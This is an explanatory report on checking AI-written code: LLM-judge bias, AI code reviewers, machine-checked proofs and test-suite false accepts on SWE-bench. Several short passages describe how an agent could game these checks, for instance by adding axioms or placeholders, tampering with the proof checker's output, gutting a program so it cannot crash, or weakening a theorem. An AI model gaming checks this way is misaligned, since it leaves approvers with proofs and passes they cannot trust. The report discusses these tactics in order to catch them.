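Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave 12 models programs to judge and asked whether each would pass particular tests. They checked the answers against the results of running the tests. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to say it had passed when GPT-5 had written the program as when an unrelated model had. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and slightly below 1 for two of the judges.

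GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so the large ratio partly reflects how rarely it made this mistake with other models' programs. The ratio isn't necessarily a sign of favouritism either, since GPT-5 may have misread the problem both when writing the program and when judging it, a common-mode failure. On medical conversations, where the criteria were more subjective, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. In a separate test on following instructions, a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

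Other studies disagree about the cause. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) found that models trying to recognise their own code mostly picked the longer or better documented program. Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly preferred its own programs until the researchers removed comments and type hints and renamed the local variables. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no self-preference when judges didn't know who had produced an answer. Labelling an answer as the judge's own raised its score, even when the label was false. But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which used medical answers, judges ranked their own answers higher than outside judges ranked them, even when names were hidden. Revealing the names slightly reduced the effect.

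Hiding names and standardising code style are easy precautions, but these results don't show that they are enough. Husain and Shankar think it is usually fine for the same model to generate outputs and judge them, as long as its verdicts match human labels. That seems reasonable if the labelled examples include enough of the generator's own failures, because a misunderstanding shared by the generator and the judge would then show up as outputs that the judge passed but humans labelled bad.

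The order in which a judge sees two outputs also affects its verdict. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that much of the error in judging code came from sensitivity to this order. The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, reversing the order the second time, and count contradictory verdicts as a tie.

### AI code reviewers

An AI code reviewer is a model judge that evaluates the code change itself. It can comment on qualities that tests don't measure, such as readability, and look for defects that the tests missed. *Precision* is the share of its reports that are right, and *recall* is the share of real defects that it reports. An approver who relies on a review with no complaints needs a reviewer with high recall.

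OpenAI chose precision for the reviewer it built into its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that developers stop using a noisy tool. They wanted the reviewer to report a problem only when the expected benefit was positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If a real bug wastes an hour, checking a report takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten, a report is worthwhile when it has at least a 21% chance of being right. A reviewer following this rule would not report a suspicion with a 20% chance of being right. That may suit a developer who will read the code anyway, but someone approving it unread might well want to know about the suspicion.

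By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. It commented on 36% of those written entirely by Codex, and 46% of these comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written changes. These figures suggest that many comments were useful, but they don't measure defects in the changes that drew no comment. The reviewer and the generator used the same underlying model, and when the researchers gave the reviewer less computing time, recall fell faster on Codex's code than on human code. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

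Two studies measured recall directly. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) collected 174 real pull requests that had each introduced a defect someone later fixed. The best of nine review systems found about a third of these defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8%, although 78% of its comments were useful, so a team could be pleased with a reviewer's comments even though it misses most defects. Some of the systems used GPT-5.2, and newer models may do better. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) found that eight leading models detected 15% to 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised, and did worse when the prompt contained more of the surrounding code. However, OpenAI's reviewer improved with access to the whole project, perhaps because it could look up what it needed and run the code.

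*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested newer models on a harder problem. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 reviewed 90 changes that agents had made to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the original tests, but stronger tests and a check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. The reviewers could run code and write their own tests. At high effort, Opus accepted 45% of the wrong changes, and no other combination of model and effort accepted fewer. It rejected 6% of the correct changes and cost about 12 cents a review. At low effort, it accepted 67% of the wrong changes.

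At the better setting, acceptance by the reviewer roughly doubles the odds that a change is correct (0.94/0.45). If a sixth of incoming changes were wrong, as the researchers estimate for Django changes that pass the original tests, the share of correct changes would rise from 83% of those submitted to 91% of those accepted. The reviewers may have done better than this suggests, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stronger test checked. The remaining 23 were too few to confirm that high effort was better than low.

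Results on short programs are very different. In Farrag (2026), *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, six models reviewed small Python and Java programs, some with planted bugs. They accepted 1% of the faulty programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones. Each program fitted on a page and came with a complete requirement, whereas Shen and colleagues chose faults that the original tests had missed.

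Farrag also found that wrong labels can make a reviewer look much worse than it is. When the models had to explain each rejection and propose a fix, they seemed to reject 20% of correct programs under the original scoring, but only 5.9% once the labels were checked. Many of the programs labelled correct had real bugs. A team that measures its own reviewer should recheck a sample of all its labels, including those the reviewer agreed with, because, as Shen and colleagues point out, rechecking only the disagreements can change labels only in the reviewer's favour.

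Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people, not decide what to merge. If a reviewer finds a third of defects, a clean review would multiply the odds that a change is correct by only 1.5 (1/0.67), even if the reviewer never flagged a correct change. The defects it reports are still useful because each one points a person to a specific place in code they would not otherwise have read.

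## What does a machine-checked proof settle, and what is left to read?

Tests and evals cover only a sample of inputs, but a machine-checked proof can cover every valid bill. It proves a *theorem*, a precise claim about the program. Anyone can write the proof, including the agent that wrote the program, because a separate program, the *proof checker*, accepts it only if every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic.

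### A theorem about the bill splitter

Here is a theorem in Lean for the weighted bill splitter. It assumes that someone has also written `split` in Lean, which can express programs as well as proofs.

```lean
def Fair (bill : Nat) (weights shares : List Nat) : Prop :=
  shares.length = weights.length ∧
  shares.sum = bill ∧
  ∀ p ∈ shares.zip weights,
    p.1 * weights.sum < bill * p.2 + weights.sum ∧
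    bill * p.2 < p.1 * weights.sum + weights.sum

theorem split_fair (bill : Nat) (weights : List Nat)
    (valid : 0 < weights.sum) :
    Fair bill weights (split bill weights) := by
  -- the proof goes here
```

A `Nat` is a whole number that can't be negative, `∧` means "and", and `∀` means "for every". `Fair` requires one share per payer and shares that add up to the bill. Its last two lines apply the closeness rule to each share (`p.1`) and the matching weight (`p.2`). The first rules out shares that are too high, and the second rules out shares that are too low. According to the theorem, the output of `split` is fair whenever the weights add up to more than zero.

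The proof is short in ordinary language. Let *T* be the total weight. Dividing the bill times a payer's weight by *T* gives a whole number *q*, which is the share rounded down, and a remainder *r* smaller than *T*. Adding this up over all payers gives

bill × *T* = *T* × (sum of the *q*s) + (sum of the *r*s)

so the number of leftover cents is the sum of the remainders divided by *T*. Each remainder is smaller than *T*, so if any cents are left over, there are fewer of them than there are payers with a remainder above zero. The loop therefore never runs out of payers to charge, and the shares add up to the bill. Nobody pays more than one extra cent, and only people whose exact share was not a whole number pay one, so every share is close enough.

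A Lean proof makes the same argument in smaller steps. For example, it has to justify "adding this up over all payers" by showing that the equation holds for an empty list and still holds after adding one more payer.

No valid proof exists for the version that rounds each share to the nearest cent, because three shares of 33 cents don't add up to 100. The checker would reject every proof an agent tried. But an agent may also fail to prove a correct program because the proof is hard, so a failed attempt doesn't show that the program is wrong.

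Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proofs one of the best uses of language models. A made-up proof does no harm, because the checker rejects it and the agent tries again. Extra attempts at a hard task mostly produced more false accepts when a test suite was the verifier, but no number of attempts makes an invalid proof step valid. Extra attempts, however, give an agent more chances to find a loophole in the theorem.

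### What the approver reads

An approver can skip the proof, however long it is, but has to read the theorem, the definitions it uses, and the list of assumptions.

Definitions can be wrong in ways that are easy to overlook. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 4 − 10 is 0. Suppose the closeness rule in `Fair` had been `p.1 * weights.sum - bill * p.2 < weights.sum`, which looks like a direct translation of the Python test. If four people split 10 cents equally, each exact share is 2.5 cents, but this definition would accept 3, 3, 3 and 1, even though the last share is 1.5 cents too low. A program that produced such splits could still have a valid proof.

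The conditions under which a theorem applies need the same attention. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which an AI tool had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The tool declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem never applies and the false claim becomes provable.

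Lean's command `#print axioms split_fair` lists every *axiom*, or statement accepted without proof, that the theorem depends on. Most Lean proofs use no axioms beyond three standard ones. An unfinished proof may contain the placeholder `sorry`, which lets the file compile with a warning and appears in the list as `sorryAx`. Rocq, an older proof language formerly called Coq, has `Admitted` for the same purpose. An agent could also add an axiom stating that `split` is always fair and then "prove" the theorem in one line, but the new axiom would appear in Lean's list.

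A list printed by the agent's own files is weaker evidence, because Lean files can run code while they compile and could tamper with the output. Lean's developers provide a tool for this called *comparator*. The reviewer supplies a file that states the theorem without a proof, and the agent supplies a file with the proof. The tool compiles the agent's file in isolation, confirms that it proves the reviewer's theorem using the same definitions and only the axioms the reviewer listed, and rechecks the proof with Lean's checker.

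Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released with its mathematics papers did not state the theorem claimed in the paper, which is the kind of problem this comparison catches. Anthropic took more care with its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude wrote in 11 days. The project compared its statement of the theorem with the one already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, confirmed that the proof had no placeholders or extra axioms, and ran it through a second checker.

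Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, so a machine-checked proof saves the approver an enormous amount of reading. The bill splitter's theorem and definition are about as long as the Python function, so a proof gives more certainty than reading the function but saves almost no reading. Proofs save the most reading when a short statement covers a lot of code. For example, developers of a blockchain, a shared ledger of payments, proved that any transaction the network accepts can pay at least its own fees. That rule fits in a sentence, but proving it by hand took four person-weeks in July 2025, according to category.xyz. The developers would now expect agents to do more than 95% of the work.

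### Proof assistants and automated verifiers

Lean and Rocq are *proof assistants*. The author of a proof gives commands, each of which reduces the current goal to simpler ones, and a small core program called the *kernel* checks the finished proof. The commands can be arbitrarily complex, because a bug in one of them can't make the kernel accept a false theorem. But Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes writing such proofs as slow and error-prone even for experts, and reports that Claude Code could complete many complex steps on its own but needed a person to manage the project.

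Automated verifiers such as Dafny (which has its own programming language) and Verus (which works on Rust) do more of the proving. The programmer writes preconditions and postconditions beside each function. The tool turns the code and its conditions into logical formulas and passes them to a *solver*, a program that searches for a proof or a counterexample.

Solvers usually need help with loops. For the bill splitter, the programmer would have to supply the invariants that assigned and leftover cents add up to the bill and that enough payers with a remainder are still to come. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that most developers have never learned to write such annotations, and describes a tool that uses language models to add them.

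Solver-based proofs can also stop working after a small edit. Leonardo de Moura, who created the solver Z3, began Lean in 2013 partly for this reason. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), Z3 caught thousands of defects at Microsoft, but minor code changes broke proofs about whole programs. An approver who relies on Dafny or Verus also has to trust the solver and the translation into formulas, which are much larger than Lean's kernel. These tools have equivalents of `sorry`, such as `assume`, and a verifier should reject new ones unless a person has approved them.

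### Connecting the proof to the code that runs

The theorem above is about a Lean function, but the app may be written in Python or Rust. Lean's whole numbers have no upper limit, whereas the Rust skeleton in the section on types stores the bill as a 64-bit number. Multiplying a bill of $100 million, in cents, by a weight of two billion would exceed the largest value 64 bits can hold. In an optimised build, the result would wrap around and the shares would be wrong, even though the theorem about the Lean version would still be true.

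The danger grows when a language model writes the Lean version, because it may leave out an error path or replace the program's actual behaviour with what such programs usually do. Tolmach and Klaus describe a benchmark in which Claude had to write a formal model of Etcd, a database that uses a published method called Raft to keep copies of its data on several machines. Claude's formal model passed every check, but it was essentially the one printed in the original Raft paper and had little to do with Etcd's code. Formal models written by leading language models scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real code.

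Testing can reduce this risk. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), agents running Claude Opus 5.5 copied functions from the main implementation of Python into Lean. Before anyone tried to prove anything, each copy had to match real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. Another agent then reviewed the work. By November, 4,071 functions had passed, and the project had produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. This is an impressive way to find bugs, but as a basis for approving code it is no stronger than the tests that connect each copy to the original.

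A mechanical translator is more reliable than a language model, because fixing one of its rules corrects every program that uses the rule. Another approach is to prove the theorem about the *binary*, the file of machine instructions that the computer runs. The proof then doesn't depend on the source language or the compiler, because a compiler bug would show up in the instructions that the proof covers.

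### Proving that 123 libraries don't crash

Anthropic and the verification company Theorem took the binary approach. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software.

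Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the project avoided writing specifications. Each library already had at least one *fuzz harness*, a short program that receives random bytes and passes them to the library. For each of 239 such entry points, the process went as follows:

1. A compiler combined the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, a family of processors with an openly published instruction set. For C and C++ code, it added detectors that turn an invalid memory access into a crash.
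2. Software generated the theorem automatically. For every input under 64 MB, the program finishes normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, whatever the modelled operating system does and wherever it places the program in memory.
3. Claude wrote a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked it.
4. If Claude found a real bug, it patched the library, and the software generated a new theorem for the patched program.

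In the last step, Claude could cheat by rewriting a program to do nothing, so that it couldn't crash. The project penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged every patch for an audit. An approver would still have to read the patches, because the theorem is about the patched program and could hold even if that program did nothing useful.

The process uncovered hundreds of bugs. Some appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a block of memory) in libexpat, a library that reads XML data. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression code follows the published standard for its format. This is a much stronger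 result than proving that the code doesn't crash.

The proofs are far too long for anyone to read. OpenNET and *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) both give a total of 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) refers to a billion. The lower figure is much more plausible, because a typical proof has about 600,000 lines, which would come to roughly 143 million for 239 entry points. OpenNET gives 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction. Lim and colleagues say that the number of tokens (the units of text that models produce and providers bill for) needed for each proof, among other things, still has to come down.

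The theorem is tiny compared with the proofs, but it includes the harness. Lim and colleagues give the example of a small library for reading data in pieces. Its read function mistakenly limits each request to the total size of the data instead of the amount remaining. The harness opens the data, reads once and closes it. The first read always starts at the beginning, where the total and the remaining amount are the same, so the harness can be proved never to crash. But a program that reads 40 bytes twice from 64 bytes of data will read 16 bytes past the end.

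The researchers then examined 29 libraries with public proofs. On average, the harnesses used only 22.1% of the functions that each library offers to other programs. A function counted as covered if it appeared in the harness at all, so even 100% wouldn't mean the proof covers every order of calls. Saying that a library has a proof could therefore give a false impression of how much the proof covers, even though the proof is sound.

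Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that turn their input into any legal sequence of calls, so that a proof would apply to every program that uses the library properly. These harnesses cover 89.3% of functions on average. Nobody has yet proved them crash-free, and that will be harder because the proof must describe every state the library can reach after any number of calls. Running the harnesses as ordinary fuzz tests has already revealed new bugs.

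The original proofs are also limited to single-threaded programs, which run one sequence of instructions at a time, on a modelled RISC-V processor. Most servers and laptops use other kinds of processor. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof about a complete Linux program for 64-bit x86, a much more common processor family whose instructions are harder to model.

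### Signal's messaging code

Google DeepMind applied a similar method to Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report that its AlphaProof Code agents wrote over three million lines of Lean proof. The proofs cover the app's core cryptographic protections, down to machine instructions. DeepMind's figure is safer to quote than the total of about 6.5 million lines in EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), which may count the same files differently.

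Cryptographers had studied the design of Signal's protocol for years, but a sound design doesn't protect anyone if the code departs from it. A theorem about the binary addresses that gap directly. Such a theorem is harder to state than "never crashes", because someone has to define what an attacker can do and what the attacker must not learn. Proofs about protocols commonly assume that the ciphers are unbreakable, so they can show that the program uses a cipher correctly but not that the cipher is strong.

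The proof covers a small program, built around Signal's library, that handles one-to-one sessions and messages. According to EconoTimes, it doesn't cover the whole library, so an approver couldn't rely on it for group chats.

Both projects can be compared with seL4, a small operating system core that became the standard example of how much work verification can take. It took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries are about 900 times as long in total as seL4's. But the seL4 theorem is much stronger, because it states that the code does what its specification requires on every input, while most of the library theorems only exclude crashes.

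### How verified software has failed

The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it appears to mean. For the library proofs, it consists of the harness and theorem, the formal description of the processor and operating system, the proof checker, and the computer the checker runs on. The original seL4 proof also assumed that the C compiler, some hand-written assembly code and the hardware worked correctly. If verified software goes wrong, the fault must be in the trusted base or in something the theorem didn't cover.

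In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) looked for such faults in three research systems that share work among several machines. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None was in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the protocols to the network, the disk and the operating system, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

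CompCert, a compiler for C, has a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program does. The proof is eight times as long as the compiler. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs and compared the results of different compilers. They reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. They found wrong-code errors in CompCert's front end, an early stage that the proof didn't yet cover. CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor also didn't limit the size of a number inside an instruction, so the compiler could produce an instruction that doesn't exist. After about six years of computing time, they had found no wrong code from the verified stages.

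A 2026 post on kirancodes.me describes a similar test of lean-zip, a compression program in Lean. One of its main theorems states that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. The author had a Claude agent attack the program with fuzzers and memory checkers for a weekend. In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a buffer overflow in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, and a bug that would let an attacker make the program stop responding. The theorem could not have ruled out the second bug, because it covers only data that the program has compressed and sets no limits on time or memory use.

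| Software | Fault | Where it was |
|---|---|---|
| Three distributed systems | 11 bugs in the code around the protocols | Unverified part |
| Three distributed systems | 3 incomplete or wrong specifications | Specification |
| Three distributed systems | 2 bugs in programs used for verification | Tool |
| CompCert | Wrong code from the early front end | Unverified part |
| CompCert | Number too large for a PowerPC instruction | Model |
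| lean-zip | Buffer overflow in Lean's runtime | Tool |
| lean-zip | Input that makes the program stop responding | Outside the round-trip theorem |

These studies looked at a handful of systems, mostly written by experts, so their bug counts don't predict how often verified code fails. They do suggest where to look for bugs. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit aimed at the places where verified code meets the rest of the system, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. A team that has proved its core code correct should therefore keep testing the complete program, especially where it reads files, uses the network or calls unverified libraries.

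To test the checker itself, a team can run the same proof through another kernel that different people wrote. According to Lean's presentation, disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone. The kernels could share a mistake, as the 27 missile programs did, but the rules they implement are few and exact.

Announcements can also lead people to overestimate what a proof covers. SP1 Hypercube runs a program and produces short cryptographic evidence that it did so correctly. In October 2025, its developer announced a project to verify "all of the core" components that execute instructions. After a bug came to light, Gunton (2026) explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the work had established strong security properties for certain parts of the system. An approver needs a list of those parts, because "formally verified" could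 refer to as little as one function or as much as the whole product.

### Is an unread proof a good reason to approve?

Kleppmann would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. He would then prefer that code to handwritten code, "with all its artisanal bugs". He accepts that the difficulty moves to the specification, which takes expertise to read, but he expects writing one to be far quicker than writing a proof by hand.

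Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, and they are enthusiastic about using AI to find bugs by formalising code. They cite Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who used a couple of short prompts to have Claude formalise one of Anthropic's software kits and got 16 changes fixing bugs and timing errors. But they object to treating such a run as evidence that the code is correct. If a model writes the description of the program, the theorem and the proof, and nobody reads the first two, the checker has confirmed only that the proof establishes that theorem for that description. An agent rewarded for finishing the proof also has an incentive to weaken the theorem when it meets a bug.

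In one study, an agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Its statements compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful to the original only 60.5% of the time, so about a third of those that compiled meant something else. In another study, on specifications for Verus, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. Having a model read the theorem for the approver is therefore risky, at least without measuring how often it misses a bad one.

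Keles holds a position between these. He wrote in December 2025 that people should test as well as verify. A year later, he considered formal verification mainstream and was very optimistic about it, but he didn't get much confidence from hearing that a system is formally verified, because verified systems still have bugs and people use the term "formally verified" for very different things.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis made the oldest objection in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, rather than by checking each step. This process exposes errors. They argued that nobody would do this for proofs about programs, because those are long and dull. They also pointed out that what people want from a program starts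 as an informal idea, and no formal method can check the step from that idea to the specification.

*The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) returns to this argument as large numbers of engineers take up verification. Gavran attributes the new interest to AI coding, which leaves people with programs of their own that they don't understand and makes verification easier to fit into everyday work. He also expects that once writing programs is very fast, the remaining gains will come from making sure they are correct.

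Proof checkers answer the part of the 1979 objection about readers. A kernel checks every step of a long proof, including those a bored colleague might skip. Nobody has read the 17.4 million lines of Lean in which Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, but six checkers accept them. Machine-checked proofs can also go through some of the social process. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had been leading his own effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, said of Claude's version that such proofs are now "robust enough to be built upon".

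Frequent changes to a program are also less of an obstacle to verification than they were in 1979. When someone edits a verified program, an agent can attempt a new proof of the same theorem, and the approver has nothing new to read unless the theorem, its definitions or its assumptions have changed. Proofs therefore suit code that agents rewrite often, such as a parser that has to get faster without changing its output.

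But turning an idea into a specification is still as informal as ever. Mathematicians have discussed the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years and agree on what it states, while the only people who know what a new billing feature should do may be the person who asked for it and whoever wrote the request down. A theorem about that feature deserves trust only if they, or someone who understands what they want, have read it and tried it on examples.

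People can also read only so much of a specification. Lim and colleagues left out two widely used encryption libraries, OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, because each offers more than 2,000 functions. A harness covering them all would have been too large to review properly, and they thought an unreviewed harness might not be fit to serve as a specification.

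## What goes wrong in code that passes its tests?

Few programs have a machine-checked proof, so most teams that approve unread code rely on tests. Researchers have measured what tests miss by more closely examining AI-written changes that passed them.

Most of these studies use *SWE-bench*, a benchmark of real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets a description of the problem and the project's code as it was before the human fix. Its change passes if the tests that came with that fix now succeed and certain older tests still do. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks left after software engineers screened for unfair tests and vague descriptions in 2024.

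### Would a maintainer merge the change?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has compared test results with human judgement twice. In the first study, *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human authors' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its changes, including four that had passed the tests, and considered none ready to merge. One of those four got the main behaviour wrong, and none of the four included adequate tests. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing change, about a third of the time people had taken to do the original tasks.

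Four changes are too few to give a rate, and both projects have strict standards. In the second, much larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, of which 265 had passed the tests. Five models wrote the changes, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each change, and asked them to review as usual but overlook missing tests.

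The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treats this figure as a measure of how much maintainers' decisions vary, and divides each model's merge rate by 68% to adjust for it. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would turn down about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, a model's adjusted merge rate was 24 percentage points below its pass rate, compared with 35 points before the adjustment.

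The adjusted figures are less certain than METR's error bars suggest, because the error bars leave out the uncertainty in the 68%. That figure is based on only 47 human changes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%. A rejection is also not always final, since human authors usually revise their work after a review. The agents had only one attempt, and METR thinks better instructions could prevent many of the rejections.

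Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to solve the problem. The technology news site The Decoder points out that many rejections were for functional errors, so the rejections were not just a matter of taste.

### How many passing changes are wrong?

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 code changes, written by three agents, that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the human author of the original fix edited, so the researchers ran all of each project's tests and found 68 faulty changes, or 7.8%.

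They then had a model look for tests on which the AI-written change and the human fix gave different results, and it found some for 29.6% of the changes. A difference doesn't prove that the AI was wrong. Of 77 of these changes they checked by hand, 22 were wrong, four were correct, and they couldn't decide about the other 51. They estimate that 11% of all passing changes were wrong, which is probably too low because it counts every undecided case as correct.

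Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, got a higher figure by having GPT-5 strengthen the tests. Of 11,041 passing changes from 30 leading agents, 2,184 (20%) failed the new tests. The researchers read the new tests and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks were too strict, because they required something specific to the human fix. The 20% figure uses the corrected tests, and it falls to 15% if those 53 tasks are excluded.

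The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which gives a rough false-accept rate for the original tests. For every 1,000 changes by this agent, 622 were correct, 166 were wrong but passed the original tests, and 212 failed them. If all 212 were wrong, the tests accepted 166 of 378 wrong changes, or 44%. If some of the 212 were correct, the rate was higher.

SWE-bench has tests written for each fix, but many everyday changes don't. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) show that passing a project's tests is then weak evidence that the change is correct. They had three models redo 212 small changes to eight open-source C programs, with one attempt per change, and two doctoral students inspected every result by hand. The best model, GPT-4o, passed the project's tests on 124 of the 157 changes that had a test suite. Only 60 of the 157 were correct,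 so at least 64 of the 124 passes were false accepts.

The video tool FFmpeg had the most extreme results. All 56 of GPT-4o's FFmpeg changes that had a test suite passed it, but only 10 of its 75 FFmpeg changes overall were correct. Human developers had often fixed a bug without adding a test for it, so the suite could show whether a change broke something else, but not whether it fixed the bug. On 15 of the 212 tasks, GPT-4o returned the code unchanged, which would usually pass such a suite.

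GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other two models were small enough to run on a laptop, so we can infer little about current agents from these success rates. But if a test suite never triggers the bug, an unfixed program will pass it, whichever agent wrote the code. This is another reason to run new tests on the old code first and check that at least one fails.

### When the tests are wrong

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3, an older OpenAI model, didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

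In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. For example, one human author fixed three problems at once, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

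OpenAI audited tasks that its model had trouble with, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty tasks it found make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and there may be others among those it didn't audit. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

A pass can be suspicious when the tests require something the task description doesn't mention. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which wasn't in the description. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from later versions of the project.

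OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Weak tests were the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks according to human reviewers, and in 4.1% according to an AI-assisted review. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that weak tests are much more common than that. On a sample of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, their stronger tests cut agents' scores by an average of 16 points, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified. Reviewers reading a test may not notice that it is weak until a wrong solution passes it.

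The company Datacurve, which has a rival benchmark, also audited SWE-Bench Pro, using a language model as the judge. According to ProPakistani's *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026), the tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that about a third of all verdicts were wrong. Since 8.5% and 24% add up to about a third, they are probably shares of all verdicts. If so, the tests accepted more than 8.5% of the wrong solutions.

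### Seven causes and what could catch them

The code faults in these studies have several causes, which need different checks. Most of the checks depend on a decision that only a person can make.

| Cause | Check that could catch it | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement nobody wrote down | A search for inputs on which plausible solutions differ | Deciding which result is right |
| A case nobody tried | Property-based tests and planted faults | Confirming the property |
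| Damage outside the tested area | All the project's tests, plus a comparison with the old program | Deciding which differences are intended |
| Poor maintainability | Linters, limits on scope, a model reviewer | Setting conventions and judging the design |
| Security | Static analysers, fuzzers, memory checkers | Deciding who may see or do what |
| Performance | Timed runs on large inputs | Choosing acceptable limits |
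| A wrong test | Running the test on several different correct solutions | Settling what the requirement means |

Unwritten requirements probably explain many of the 51 changes that Wang and colleagues couldn't classify, because no tool can work out which result users want if nobody has said. The human fix doesn't always show which result is wanted either. In one of the C programs, the description said a function should return 0 when its input was of the wrong type, but the human author's code returned −1.

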